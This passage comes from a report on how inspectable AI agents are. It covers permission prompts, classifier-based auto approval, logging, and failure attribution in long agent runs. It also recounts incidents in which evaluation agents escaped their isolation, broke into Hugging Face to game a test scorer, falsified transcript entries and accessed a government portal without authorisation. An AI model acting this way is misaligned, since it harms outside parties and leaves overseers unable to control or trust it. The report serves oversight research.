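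An inspector needs to read the policy that was derived from the owner's instructions. If the owner writes "small refunds are fine" and a model turns this into a limit of $500, the inspector can't learn that limit from the owner's sentence.

Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in the systems they examined: little effort for the user, a formal specification, and enforcement that always gives the same answer. Each quality appears in 11 or 12 of the systems, but no system has all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

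Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 by setting a permission, giving the agent a task and watching what it did. With the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting on, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the request as needing no approval. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder, and old sessions kept the access when reopened. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser, where it opened Gmail without the approval that the ordinary chat mode required.

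The companies may have changed these products since. All five are closed, so Michael and Roesner could infer the internal rules only from what the agents did. They found the draft by comparing a setting with a log of actual requests, which few users would think to do.

### Approval prompts and the people who answer them

An approval prompt is the most readable control because it shows one action for a person to approve or reject. It limits the agent only if that person reads and understands it. *Let the Agent Do It?* combined interviews with 18 software practitioners, held between June and August 2026, with a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. About three-quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more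 closely. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because people tend to overstate their own diligence.

A user can read a permission prompt carefully and still approve a harmful action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those reports, users had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

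An approval prompt for one action can also hide what several actions do together. For example, each of the shop's two refund requests would look reasonable on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to earlier actions and shows their combined consequences.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. These rates don't prove that users have stopped reading the prompts, since most requests are probably safe. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they do push back when a request seems worth their attention.

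Anthropic then ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful.

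One alternative is to let people set rules in advance. In Yan's user study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action, another reviewed only those a model flagged, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. The group that set rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for the group that reviewed every action and 54% for the group that reviewed only flagged ones.

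Rules like these are easy to inspect, but most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison with the model was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment, and participants had nothing real at stake. Still, an inspector who finds a page of "ask" rules learns only that what happened depended on the user's later answers.

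Software can also try to predict those answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to decide whether an assistant could share their data in each of 20 scenarios. In five of these, the request included data that the task didn't need. They then built a system that predicted a person's decisions from their past decisions and those of similar people. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% of those it was confident about. Without any of the person's past decisions, it predicted 66.9% correctly.

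A system that accurately predicts people's permission choices can still grant too much access, because it will copy their over-sharing. All but 3% of participants shared data that the task did not need. Similarly, *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. The owner would also have no list of rules to read, since the policy would consist of predictions from past choices.

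### Handing approval to a classifier

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with decisions by a separate model, called the classifier. Anthropic describes three tiers of actions. Actions that only read information or are covered by narrow allow rules run immediately. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because developers can usually reverse them. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside services.

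The classifier's instructions include more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion or sending internal data outside. Users can edit these rules and print the defaults with one command. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could mislead it, or the tool results, which may contain an attacker's instructions. A fast filter outputs a one-token yes or no, and only the actions it flags go on to a slower check that reasons in writing.

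If the shop's agent worked this way, the classifier would receive both refund requests, which are tool calls, but not the price of the order or the payment company's confirmation, which are tool results. It might detect the repetition, but it could not compare the refund amount with what the customer had paid.

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it tested the system's classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and the classifier mistakenly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for Claude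 to overwrite the branch's history.

In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people had mostly approved. Its advantage over people didn't shrink as sessions grew longer. Having a person review the commands that auto mode let through would have helped little in this test, because testers refused only 6 of those 116 commands.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and another model graded the harm.

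An independent test was much less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits, such as how much the agent could change, were not. They examined 253 actions, and auto mode missed 81% of those that went too far. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the figure doesn't predict the miss rate in everyday use. File edits inside the project also bypass the classifier, which may explain some of the misses. The test dates from April 2026. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, cutting the miss rate on a set of artificial attacks from 12% to 7%.

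Critics of automatic approval can also object that a classifier's judgement is harder to inspect than a fixed rule. Anyone who reads a rule that blocks refunds above $100 knows it will block a request for $140. The owner could read all of the classifier's criteria and still have to run it to learn whether it would allow that refund. If the fast filter allows an action, there is no written reasoning for the decision, and an owner investigating a loss would mostly be looking at actions the classifier allowed.

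The name "auto mode" also doesn't identify which model was the classifier that made the decisions. In the March version, it was Claude Sonnet 4.6. For a later comparison, *Shall We Approve?* (2026) set the classifier to GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

The objection is sound, but it also applies to people. A click doesn't reveal an approver's reasoning, whereas an engineer can run the same thousand actions through a classifier and count its mistakes. Yan's study of instruction files also showed that fixed rules cover only part of what people care about. A program can enforce a refund limit exactly, but a model's judgement may be the best available check for rules that depend on meaning, such as those about customers' privacy. The owner could use a fixed limit for refunds and a classifier for the rest. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

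Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, agrees that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but he points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also doubts that any classifier could stop an attack in which the agent follows a project's setup instructions and installs a harmless-looking package that steals data. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which reduces their effective permissions instead of relying on a check to block dangerous actions. This setup is also easier to inspect, because an agent can't misuse a key it doesn't have, even if a model misjudges its actions.

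### Permissions at the time of the action

Suppose the owner lowers the payment key's limit to $100 after the double refund. A month later, an auditor finds a key that can't refund more than $100 and a record of two $140 refunds. Without knowing the key's earlier limit, the auditor might conclude that someone forged the record or that the agent used another key.

Permissions also change when nobody edits the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode in March as an optional preview. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode unless the user or organisation had chosen otherwise. Programs that run Claude Code unattended still start with manual approval.

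When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, because they would let commands skip the classifier. It leaves the settings file unchanged and restores the rules when the user leaves auto mode. Two runs with identical settings files can therefore have different effective permissions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* adds that a sub-agent's own permission setting has no effect if the main agent is in auto mode, and that a resumed session doesn't always return to its earlier mode.

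For these reasons, the harness should save the permissions in force with each action. A useful entry would contain:

- the permission mode and the rules that applied
- the tools available and the sandbox's limits
- an identifier for the credential, with its scopes and expiry time
- which check allowed the action: a rule, a person or a classifier
- for a classifier, the model and the version of its criteria

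Recording the rules in force for each action goes beyond the approval number that researchers already recommend for action records. It can take little space, because the harness can store one full copy of each version of the rules and put only its fingerprint in each entry. But the harness can't save rules it doesn't have access to. The $5,000 limit on the shop's key exists only at the payment company, so the auditor would also need that company's history of changes to the key.

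## How much work is it to read what an agent did?

Even if the supplier's record contains everything recommended in the earlier sections, the shop owner still has to find the few entries, out of several thousand, that explain the second refund.

### Why a complete record can be hard to read

Agents now work for much longer without supervision. Boris Cherny (bcherny) of Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that when Claude Code first came out, its model could run for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but that a year later Claude often ran for minutes, hours or days. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs of programming, web, travel-planning and other tasks, with an average of 156 recorded steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies 2,518 runs, which averaged 28 steps for software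 repair and 33 for terminal work. The longest had 200 steps. Research groups count steps differently, so these averages aren't strictly comparable.

If each step of a 156-step run produced 300 words of text, the record would be about 47,000 words long and take about three hours to read.

Records are harder to follow when several agents share the work. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) points out that a chronological log mixes the steps of different agents, so a request and its result may be far apart. Agents also repeat or reword each other's findings, which fills the log with near-copies. If one of the shop's sub-agents read the emails, another checked orders and a third paid refunds, the two refunds for order 1187 might be hundreds of entries apart, with entries about other customers in between.

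A reader may also need to go back many steps to understand a mistake. In one of Zhang and colleagues' travel-planning runs, an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as the price of a two-night stay. Later steps checked the plan and corrected the budget for food and activities, but they kept the wrong hotel total to the end. A reader who looked only at those checks would see an agent carefully correcting its work. In half of the 1,140 runs, at least 48 steps followed the original mistake, and in 28.4% more than 100 did.

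In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step looked correct, so reading only the end of a run often misses the failure. Some harmful runs are also scored as successes. One agent that ran out of disk space was scored as having solved its task even though it had deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Searching the record for suspicious words is unreliable too, because a keyword scan missed 77% of the unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found.

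### How often models find the faulty step

Researchers have tried having a language model do the reading. They give it the record of a failed run, ask which step caused the failure, and compare its answer with the step that people marked. In 2025, on an early test called Who&When, which used 184 logs from teams of agents, the best of three methods named the right step in only 14.2% of cases. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, attributes this partly to models' trouble finding specific information in long texts. Models that accept very long inputs also did poorly on TRAIL, another 2025 test, in which annotators marked the place, type and severity of each error. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) notes that TRAIL's programming traces are markedly longer than its research traces and have more tool calls per task.

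Newer models do better on the older test, Who&When. Zhang and colleagues reran the three original methods and two later ones with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, and all five scored between 30.4% and 36.4%. On the longer runs of LongRCA Bench, the same five methods scored between 2.8% and 13.2%. The two tests also differ in their tasks, so length may not explain the whole drop.

| Test | Runs | Best result for the exact step |
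|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 methods | 184 runs by teams of agents | 14.2% |
| Who&When, five methods with a 2026 model | The same runs | 36.4% |
| Who&When Pro | 6,257 runs with planted errors | 90.9% |
| TraceElephant | 218 runs with natural errors | 27.1% |
| TRAVERSE | Software and computer-use runs with natural errors | 26.8% for software and 32.3% for computer use, among six leading models |
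| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 long runs with natural errors | 24.1%, or 31.5% with a stronger model on a sample of 200 |

The 90.9% result, on planted errors, comes from *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its method learns from labelled failures which words and fragments of text tend to mark the faulty step. The same method scored 27.1% when trained from scratch on natural failures. The runs with planted errors had about 6 candidate steps each, against 27 in the natural ones, so there were far fewer wrong answers to choose from. Planted errors may also share wording that a method can learn to recognise, which would not help the shop owner.

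Scores can also look better than they are. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step as the decisive one was right in 67% to 96% of their own test runs, without reading any of them. Most of those agents had given up, and the labelling rule marks the point where they gave up, which is usually at the end. A replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. TRAVERSE avoids the problem because the first mistakes in its runs occur at many different points.

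Rahman and colleagues found no clear turning point in about 43% of failed runs, where the trouble built up gradually. Even an approximate location for a mistake can save a reader time. The method in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) chose a step within five steps of the one marked as the mistake in 72.8% of cases. A reader who checked only the chosen step and the five on either side would read eleven steps instead of the whole run, but would miss the mistake about 27% of the time.

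Identifying the responsible agent is easier than identifying the responsible step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports this for every method it compares. On LongRCA Bench, the best method named the right role in 51.1% of runs. But always choosing the role most often at fault in each type of task would have scored 40.3%, so much of the best method's score was achievable without reading the runs.

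Training a model to find mistakes helps more than making it larger. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, on steps that people had labelled. It located first mistakes better than the leading models they tested, which were from early 2026 and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Scout also raised agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a terminal, from 81.8% to 90.2% by choosing among several attempts at each task. The newest models aren't necessarily much better at finding mistakes, since GPT-6 Astra was among the four models that mostly failed to find the most damaging step in the restart experiments described in the section on replay.

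A business also has to decide which runs to read at all. Naagarajan and Streif used a model to judge whether each run had failed, and it flagged 99% of them. Even a much better monitor would raise many false alarms when failures are rare. If 20 of the shop's 1,000 runs failed, a monitor that caught 70% of the failures and wrongly flagged 10% of the good runs would produce 14 real alarms and 98 false ones. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people read first.

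### How well people find mistakes

People disagree about where a run went wrong, even when they have the whole record. Zhang and colleagues had 22 computer science students mark the faulty steps in LongRCA Bench. Two students marking the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. Experts settled the disagreements to produce the final answers. A score of 24.1% against those answers is therefore not as bad as it sounds, because two careful readers might not agree either. The annotators for TRAVERSE agreed more often, perhaps because most of its runs are much shorter.

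The students who marked LongRCA Bench already knew that each run had failed, which the shop owner usually wouldn't know. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents on several tasks. They ran tests and looked at the agents' output, but often did not produce the evidence needed to expose a hidden defect. Some misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, but the share of defects they caught varied widely, so they couldn't use their confidence to tell which reviews had failed.

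A clearer display does not necessarily fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. When participants were shown a long list of steps with summaries in between, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Faster checks would help the shop owner, but greater confidence without greater accuracy could lead to less checking.

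### Organising a record around the reader's question

A reader rarely wants to go through a log from top to bottom. The owner starts with a claim, such as the agent's message that "order 1187 has been refunded", and wants to know what supports it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, built a tool for this kind of reading. It runs alongside a programming agent and arranges the session in three layers:

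1. Trace records are the original messages, tool calls and results, which ordinary code copies from the agent's transcript.
2. Evidence nodes group records that belong together, such as a command and its output.
3. Workflow nodes group the evidence into phases, such as planning, inspecting data, making changes and checking the result.

Files, tables and plots have their own nodes. Labelled links show, for example, which action produced a file, which test checked it and which result supports a claim. The owner could start from the agent's statement about the refund and follow the links back to the payment company's confirmation. If the agent had no confirmation, a missing link would be a reason to look closer.

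A model builds the two upper layers, so they are an interpretation and may be wrong. LEDGER keeps the original records unchanged and logs how the model built the graph, which helps a reader tell the agent's mistakes from LEDGER's. Kim and colleagues demonstrate it on two sessions, one analysing air-quality data and one changing code, but do not measure whether readers find more errors or finish sooner.

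Grouping also reduces the work models have to do. Luo and colleagues start from the final result and follow the handoffs between agents backwards, collecting the steps that contributed to that result. They replace repeated text with a pointer to where it first appeared, but keep a separate entry for every collected step. On Who&When and LongRCA Bench, this approach was only 1.84 to 3.26 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method but used 66% to 90% fewer tokens, so its main benefit is lower token use.

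Keeping an agent's intermediate files can matter as much as grouping its steps. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye et al., 2026) presents QuantHarness, which turns a written request for a trading strategy into tested code. A repair can make faulty code run by changing the trading rule, and the finished code would not reveal the change. QuantHarness therefore keeps each stage's instructions and output, including output that failed a check, along with the results of tool calls and the decisions to move from one stage to the next. When it accepts a strategy, it links the final code to the files and decisions behind it.

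Mao and colleagues compared three ways of auditing 44 run records. An auditor recovered 100% of the requested evidence from QuantHarness's organised view, 43.2% from the same files without that organisation, and 27.6% from the final outputs alone. Only the organised view allowed the auditor to replay the decisions. Because the first two conditions used the same files, the difference between them came from how the files were arranged. But the test covered one system in one domain, rule-based trading in Chinese shares, and the team that designed the record also designed the test. The record may help less with questions its designers did not foresee.

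### The dispute over "Read 3 files"

Early versions of Claude Code listed each file as the agent read it. Version 2.1.20 replaced the names with a line such as "Read 3 files", and users had to press a key to see more. By February 2026 many developers were complaining. The Register covered the dispute on 16 February under the headline *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*, which beardyw (2026) posted to Hacker News.

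Users mainly said they had lost the chance to step in early. One described interrupting Claude when it opened the wrong files and adding context, which saved thousands of tokens. A chief technology officer explained that in a large company's code, files containing the word "payment" may belong to entirely different parts of the business. The officer wanted to see the file names for the first few seconds, confirm that Claude was looking in the right place and then move on to something else. Several people asked what anyone could do with only the number of files.

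Cherny replied that runs had become longer and made many more tool calls, so the full output could overwhelm people in a terminal. Anthropic wanted to show the most relevant information first and let users open the rest. Staff had used the new display for more than a month before its release. He said most users preferred it but admitted it had "missed the mark" for some. He also said many terminals are slow to display a lot of text. Other users rejected that explanation, since terminals have handled far more text for decades.

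Anthropic responded by changing verbose mode, which had previously printed much more detail, to show file paths. The agent's thinking and the output of sub-agents and hooks moved behind the Ctrl+O shortcut. Because the setting kept its old name, many users didn't realise it had changed and went on objecting that they wanted only the file names. Cherny agreed that Anthropic should probably have renamed it. The change also caused trouble for a user whose scripts relied on the old verbose output for their logs.

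The change removed detail from the display but not from the session logs on the user's own disk. According to Tessl, a company that distributes add-ons for agents, one user's tool rebuilt the missing detail from those logs. No tool could do this for Claude's hidden reasoning, because the logs don't contain it.

### Quiet and detailed defaults

Showing detailed output by default gives people a chance to notice a mistake while the agent is working, but if most lines are routine, they may stop reading, as many do with approval prompts. Showing less by default keeps the screen readable, but it mostly disadvantages people who don't know that more detail exists or what to look for. Developers can find a setting or search a log file, but a shop owner is more likely to take what appears on the screen as the full account.

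The right amount of detail also depends on whether anyone is watching. One Hacker News commenter observed that Anthropic's change makes more sense for teams of agents that work for hours by themselves. In a July 2026 interview with Willison, Anthropic's Cat Wu recalled that early users of Claude Code had to monitor every small thing it tried to do. If an agent runs overnight, nobody will interrupt it, so a live list of file names has little value and its owner needs a good record to read in the morning.

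A short display can still contain the detail that matters. In the shop example, "Handled 60 emails, issued 4 refunds" would hide the fault, but four lines giving each refund's order number and amount would take a few seconds to read and would show order 1187 twice. Reading a file is usually harmless, so a count may be enough for many users, although the developers' complaints show that file names can reveal a misunderstanding before it causes damage. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders should each have their own line, because the reader may have only a short time to stop or correct them.

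### When an AI writes the summary

A model could read the whole record and summarize what happened for the owner. This could cut three hours of reading to a minute, and the summary may be enough for most runs, where nothing went wrong. It would also help people who can't read code or tool output.

But the owner can't see what the summary leaves out. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which compacted contexts kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. A separate step that first extracted the constraints and kept them word for word preserved most of them. A summary for a human reader has a different purpose and might do better, but it could also omit constraints. If it omitted the $100 approval rule, the two refunds would look like ordinary customer service.

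A model can also misjudge what it includes in a summary. The same models that struggle to find a faulty step would be writing these summaries. Rahman and colleagues found that every leading model they tested was biased, either flagging too many correct runs or missing real failures. AI analysts also made errors in the investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the next section describes. Summarizing with a different model from the one that ran the agent might avoid some shared mistakes, but both models could still overlook the same things.

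A summary is safer when the reader can easily check it against the record. Zhang and colleagues gave their annotators AI summaries of each run to help them find their way around the log. The summaries did not judge what caused the failure, and the annotators had to support every answer with evidence from the original log. The owner's software could similarly link each sentence of a summary to the entries behind it, and use ordinary code to list the refunds from the payment records. The owner would then rely on the model only for the parts that need interpretation, and could open the original entries whenever the amounts didn't add up.

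## What does hidden behaviour cost when something goes wrong?

The second refund cost the shop $140. The owner may also have to pay an engineer to work out what happened, and may switch the agent off for a few days because nobody knows which other orders it mishandled. These extra costs can exceed the original loss, and they are higher when the owner can see less of what the agent did.

### A formula for the cost of a failure

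The cost can be split into three parts:

cost of a failure = harm per hour × hours undetected + reconstruction + precautions

Reconstruction is the work of finding out what happened. Precautions are the steps people take because they don't know how far the failure went, such as replacing keys that may be safe. The formula is an accounting method original to this report and does not come from a published study.

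Suppose the compaction fault keeps recurring, and the agent wrongly pays out an average of $10 an hour. In an inspectable version of the system, the daily summary lists each refund by order number. The owner spots a duplicate after 8 hours, and an engineer who charges $100 an hour finds the missing confirmation in one hour. The list also shows which orders went wrong, so the owner needs no further precautions.

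In a hidden version, the summary gives only the number of emails handled. The owner notices the loss on an account statement after 10 days. The engineer needs 20 hours, because the record has no approvals and nobody can read the compacted context. Meanwhile the owner switches the agent off for three days and pays someone $300 a day to answer the email.

| Part of the cost | Inspectable version | Hidden version |
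|---|---|---|
| Harm before detection | $10 × 8 hours = $80 | $10 × 240 hours = $2,400 |
| Reconstruction | $100 | $100 × 20 hours = $2,000 |
| Precautions | $0 | $300 × 3 days = $900 |
| Total | $180 | $5,300 |

The numbers are invented and illustrate only how hiding can raise each part while the fault stays the same. The formula assumes harm builds up at a steady rate. If an agent emptied the shop's account in one minute, noticing an hour sooner would save nothing. The formula also leaves out lawsuits, lost trust and the everyday expense of keeping good records.

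### Hiding by the agent, the harness or the provider

An agent hides its behaviour when it leaves something out of its report to the user or falsifies the record of its run. This mainly makes it more work to reconstruct what happened, because investigators have to check the record against sources that the agent couldn't change.

A harness can hide behaviour without anyone intending it. If the screen shows only "Read 3 files", the user may take longer to notice a mistake. If the software never stores the information, as with Copilot's missing log entries, it may be impossible to reconstruct what happened.

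A provider hides behaviour when it knows something about an agent or model that a customer or an affected outsider doesn't. When something goes wrong, the provider may then stop counting the hours an incident takes while the outsider is still dealing with it.

### How long the Hugging Face attack went unrecognised

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It intended the agents taking the test to work separately, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents bypassed both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code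 repositories.

OpenAI's account, the Axios report and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* give the following dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and notices agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports suspicious activity. Staff on call decide that the evaluation can continue |
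| 8 July | After OpenAI has rebuilt the affected service, agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents first run code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation of agents on its own systems |
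| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI therefore took nine days to learn that its agents had run code on another company's servers. The delay probably added little to the harm at Hugging Face, which had already detected the intrusion and responded, and many of the agents' runs had ended by 12 July. The delay mattered more inside OpenAI, where agents kept compromising its research systems until 19 July.

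The agents' reasoning text often openly described what they were doing. OpenAI had software to monitor such text and used it on many training runs and most internal programming work, but not on these evaluations. When OpenAI later tested its current monitoring system on the incident, it found that the system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

This is the closest thing to a measurement of what monitoring could have saved. If the page had led staff to stop the evaluation, Hugging Face would have had no break-in to investigate. However, OpenAI tested its own software and had improved its ability to spot this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened, so the version available in early July might have done worse. An alert helps only if people act on it, and the staff who received one on 27 June let the evaluation continue.

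### How Hugging Face rebuilt the attack

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from between 9 and 13 July. The agents produced them in about 108 hours, but a person reading one a minute would need about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Hugging Face grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, which would still take more than 100 hours to read at the same rate. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed, so an investigator would spend most of that time on attempts that did no damage.

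Hugging Face used AI models to analyse a security incident and estimated that they did in hours what would usually take days (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The safety filters of commercial models had blocked the material, so Hugging Face ended up using an open-weight model, which it could run on its own computers.

Hugging Face was lucky to have some of this evidence. The agents had been working from an outside machine, according to a summary of the company's timeline reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine and matched them with its own.

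Hugging Face still couldn't identify the attacker from those logs, and on 16 July it wrote that it did not know which model was involved. Hugging Face and OpenAI made the connection only when they compared evidence. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

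The logs also did not fully show the agents' motive. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Investigators who later read the agents' reasoning text found that the agents could already produce the required answers within hours of finding one another. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. An outsider with a good record of actions can therefore work out most of what happened and still be wrong about the purpose. This matters for preventing a repeat, because better protection of the answers would not have removed the motive.

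Precautions probably took a lot of work too, although no total is available. On 16 July Hugging Face hadn't finished checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. It replaced the credentials it knew were affected, began replacing others as a precaution, and recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent activity. It later found that the agents had accessed customer content in only five datasets, all apparently connected with the test. If 100,000 users had each spent five minutes following the advice, they would have spent more than 8,000 hours in total, about 28 times as long as it would take to read the whole action log. The advice was still sensible, given what the company knew at the time.

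### Six days with OpenAI's records

OpenAI invited investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

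The investigators used about $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, excluding salaries. People could not have read the transcripts themselves, because many ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, a person would need about 50 hours per transcript and 65,000 hours for all of them, more than 30 years of full-time work.

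The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available, so the investigators estimated them. Without times, it is hard to tell whether an agent thought of something itself or copied it from another agent.

To estimate how much activity was missing from the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They found the action for 93 messages, could identify only the agent for six, and couldn't trace the last one at all. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the board's activity, though with a sample of 100 the true figure could plausibly lie between about 86% and 97%.

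Some of the gaps came from the harness. When the system restarted an agent's container, part of the agent's recent activity disappeared from its transcript. By a separate estimate, this removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Other transcripts ended too early.

Roughly 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified. The ones the investigators found were small, easily recognised tests, apparently aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at people, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler cases. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues don't address the difference, because the two reports came out on the same day and they had not seen OpenAI's beforehand. Even a few false entries can mean a lot of extra checking, since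 an investigator who knows that roughly one transcript in fourteen contains a false entry, but not which ones, has reason to check them all.

The AI analysts were another source of error. The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These reports were often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings. The analysts tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and some of their mistakes went unnoticed for a while. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them, though they saw no sign of this. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

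Their conclusions changed with each new batch of data. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more during the first visit. The full contents of the message board arrived late on the last day. After the second visit, their analysis suggested that these transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI put the share at about 30%. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen with a simple search for any agent that had used the board. They discovered the falsified entries only then, because an earlier search for deception had missed them.

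The investigators also found that they had misread "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages as a project stage. It was part of an agent's name, usually an agent that had assigned hundreds of tasks to others. If the investigation had ended after its planned two days, they would have missed that coordinator's role and relied on an unrepresentative set of transcripts.

### Eighty-four days before Services Australia heard

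Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to the agency's Medicare statistics portal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the access occurred on 18 June, and that OpenAI discovered it in August and first notified the government on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the access to 19 June because it was already early morning in Australia.

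OpenAI may not have known about the incident for the first 55 days of the 84-day gap. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, but the company did not tell Services Australia for the remaining 29 days. During that time, only OpenAI's own process kept the information from the agency.

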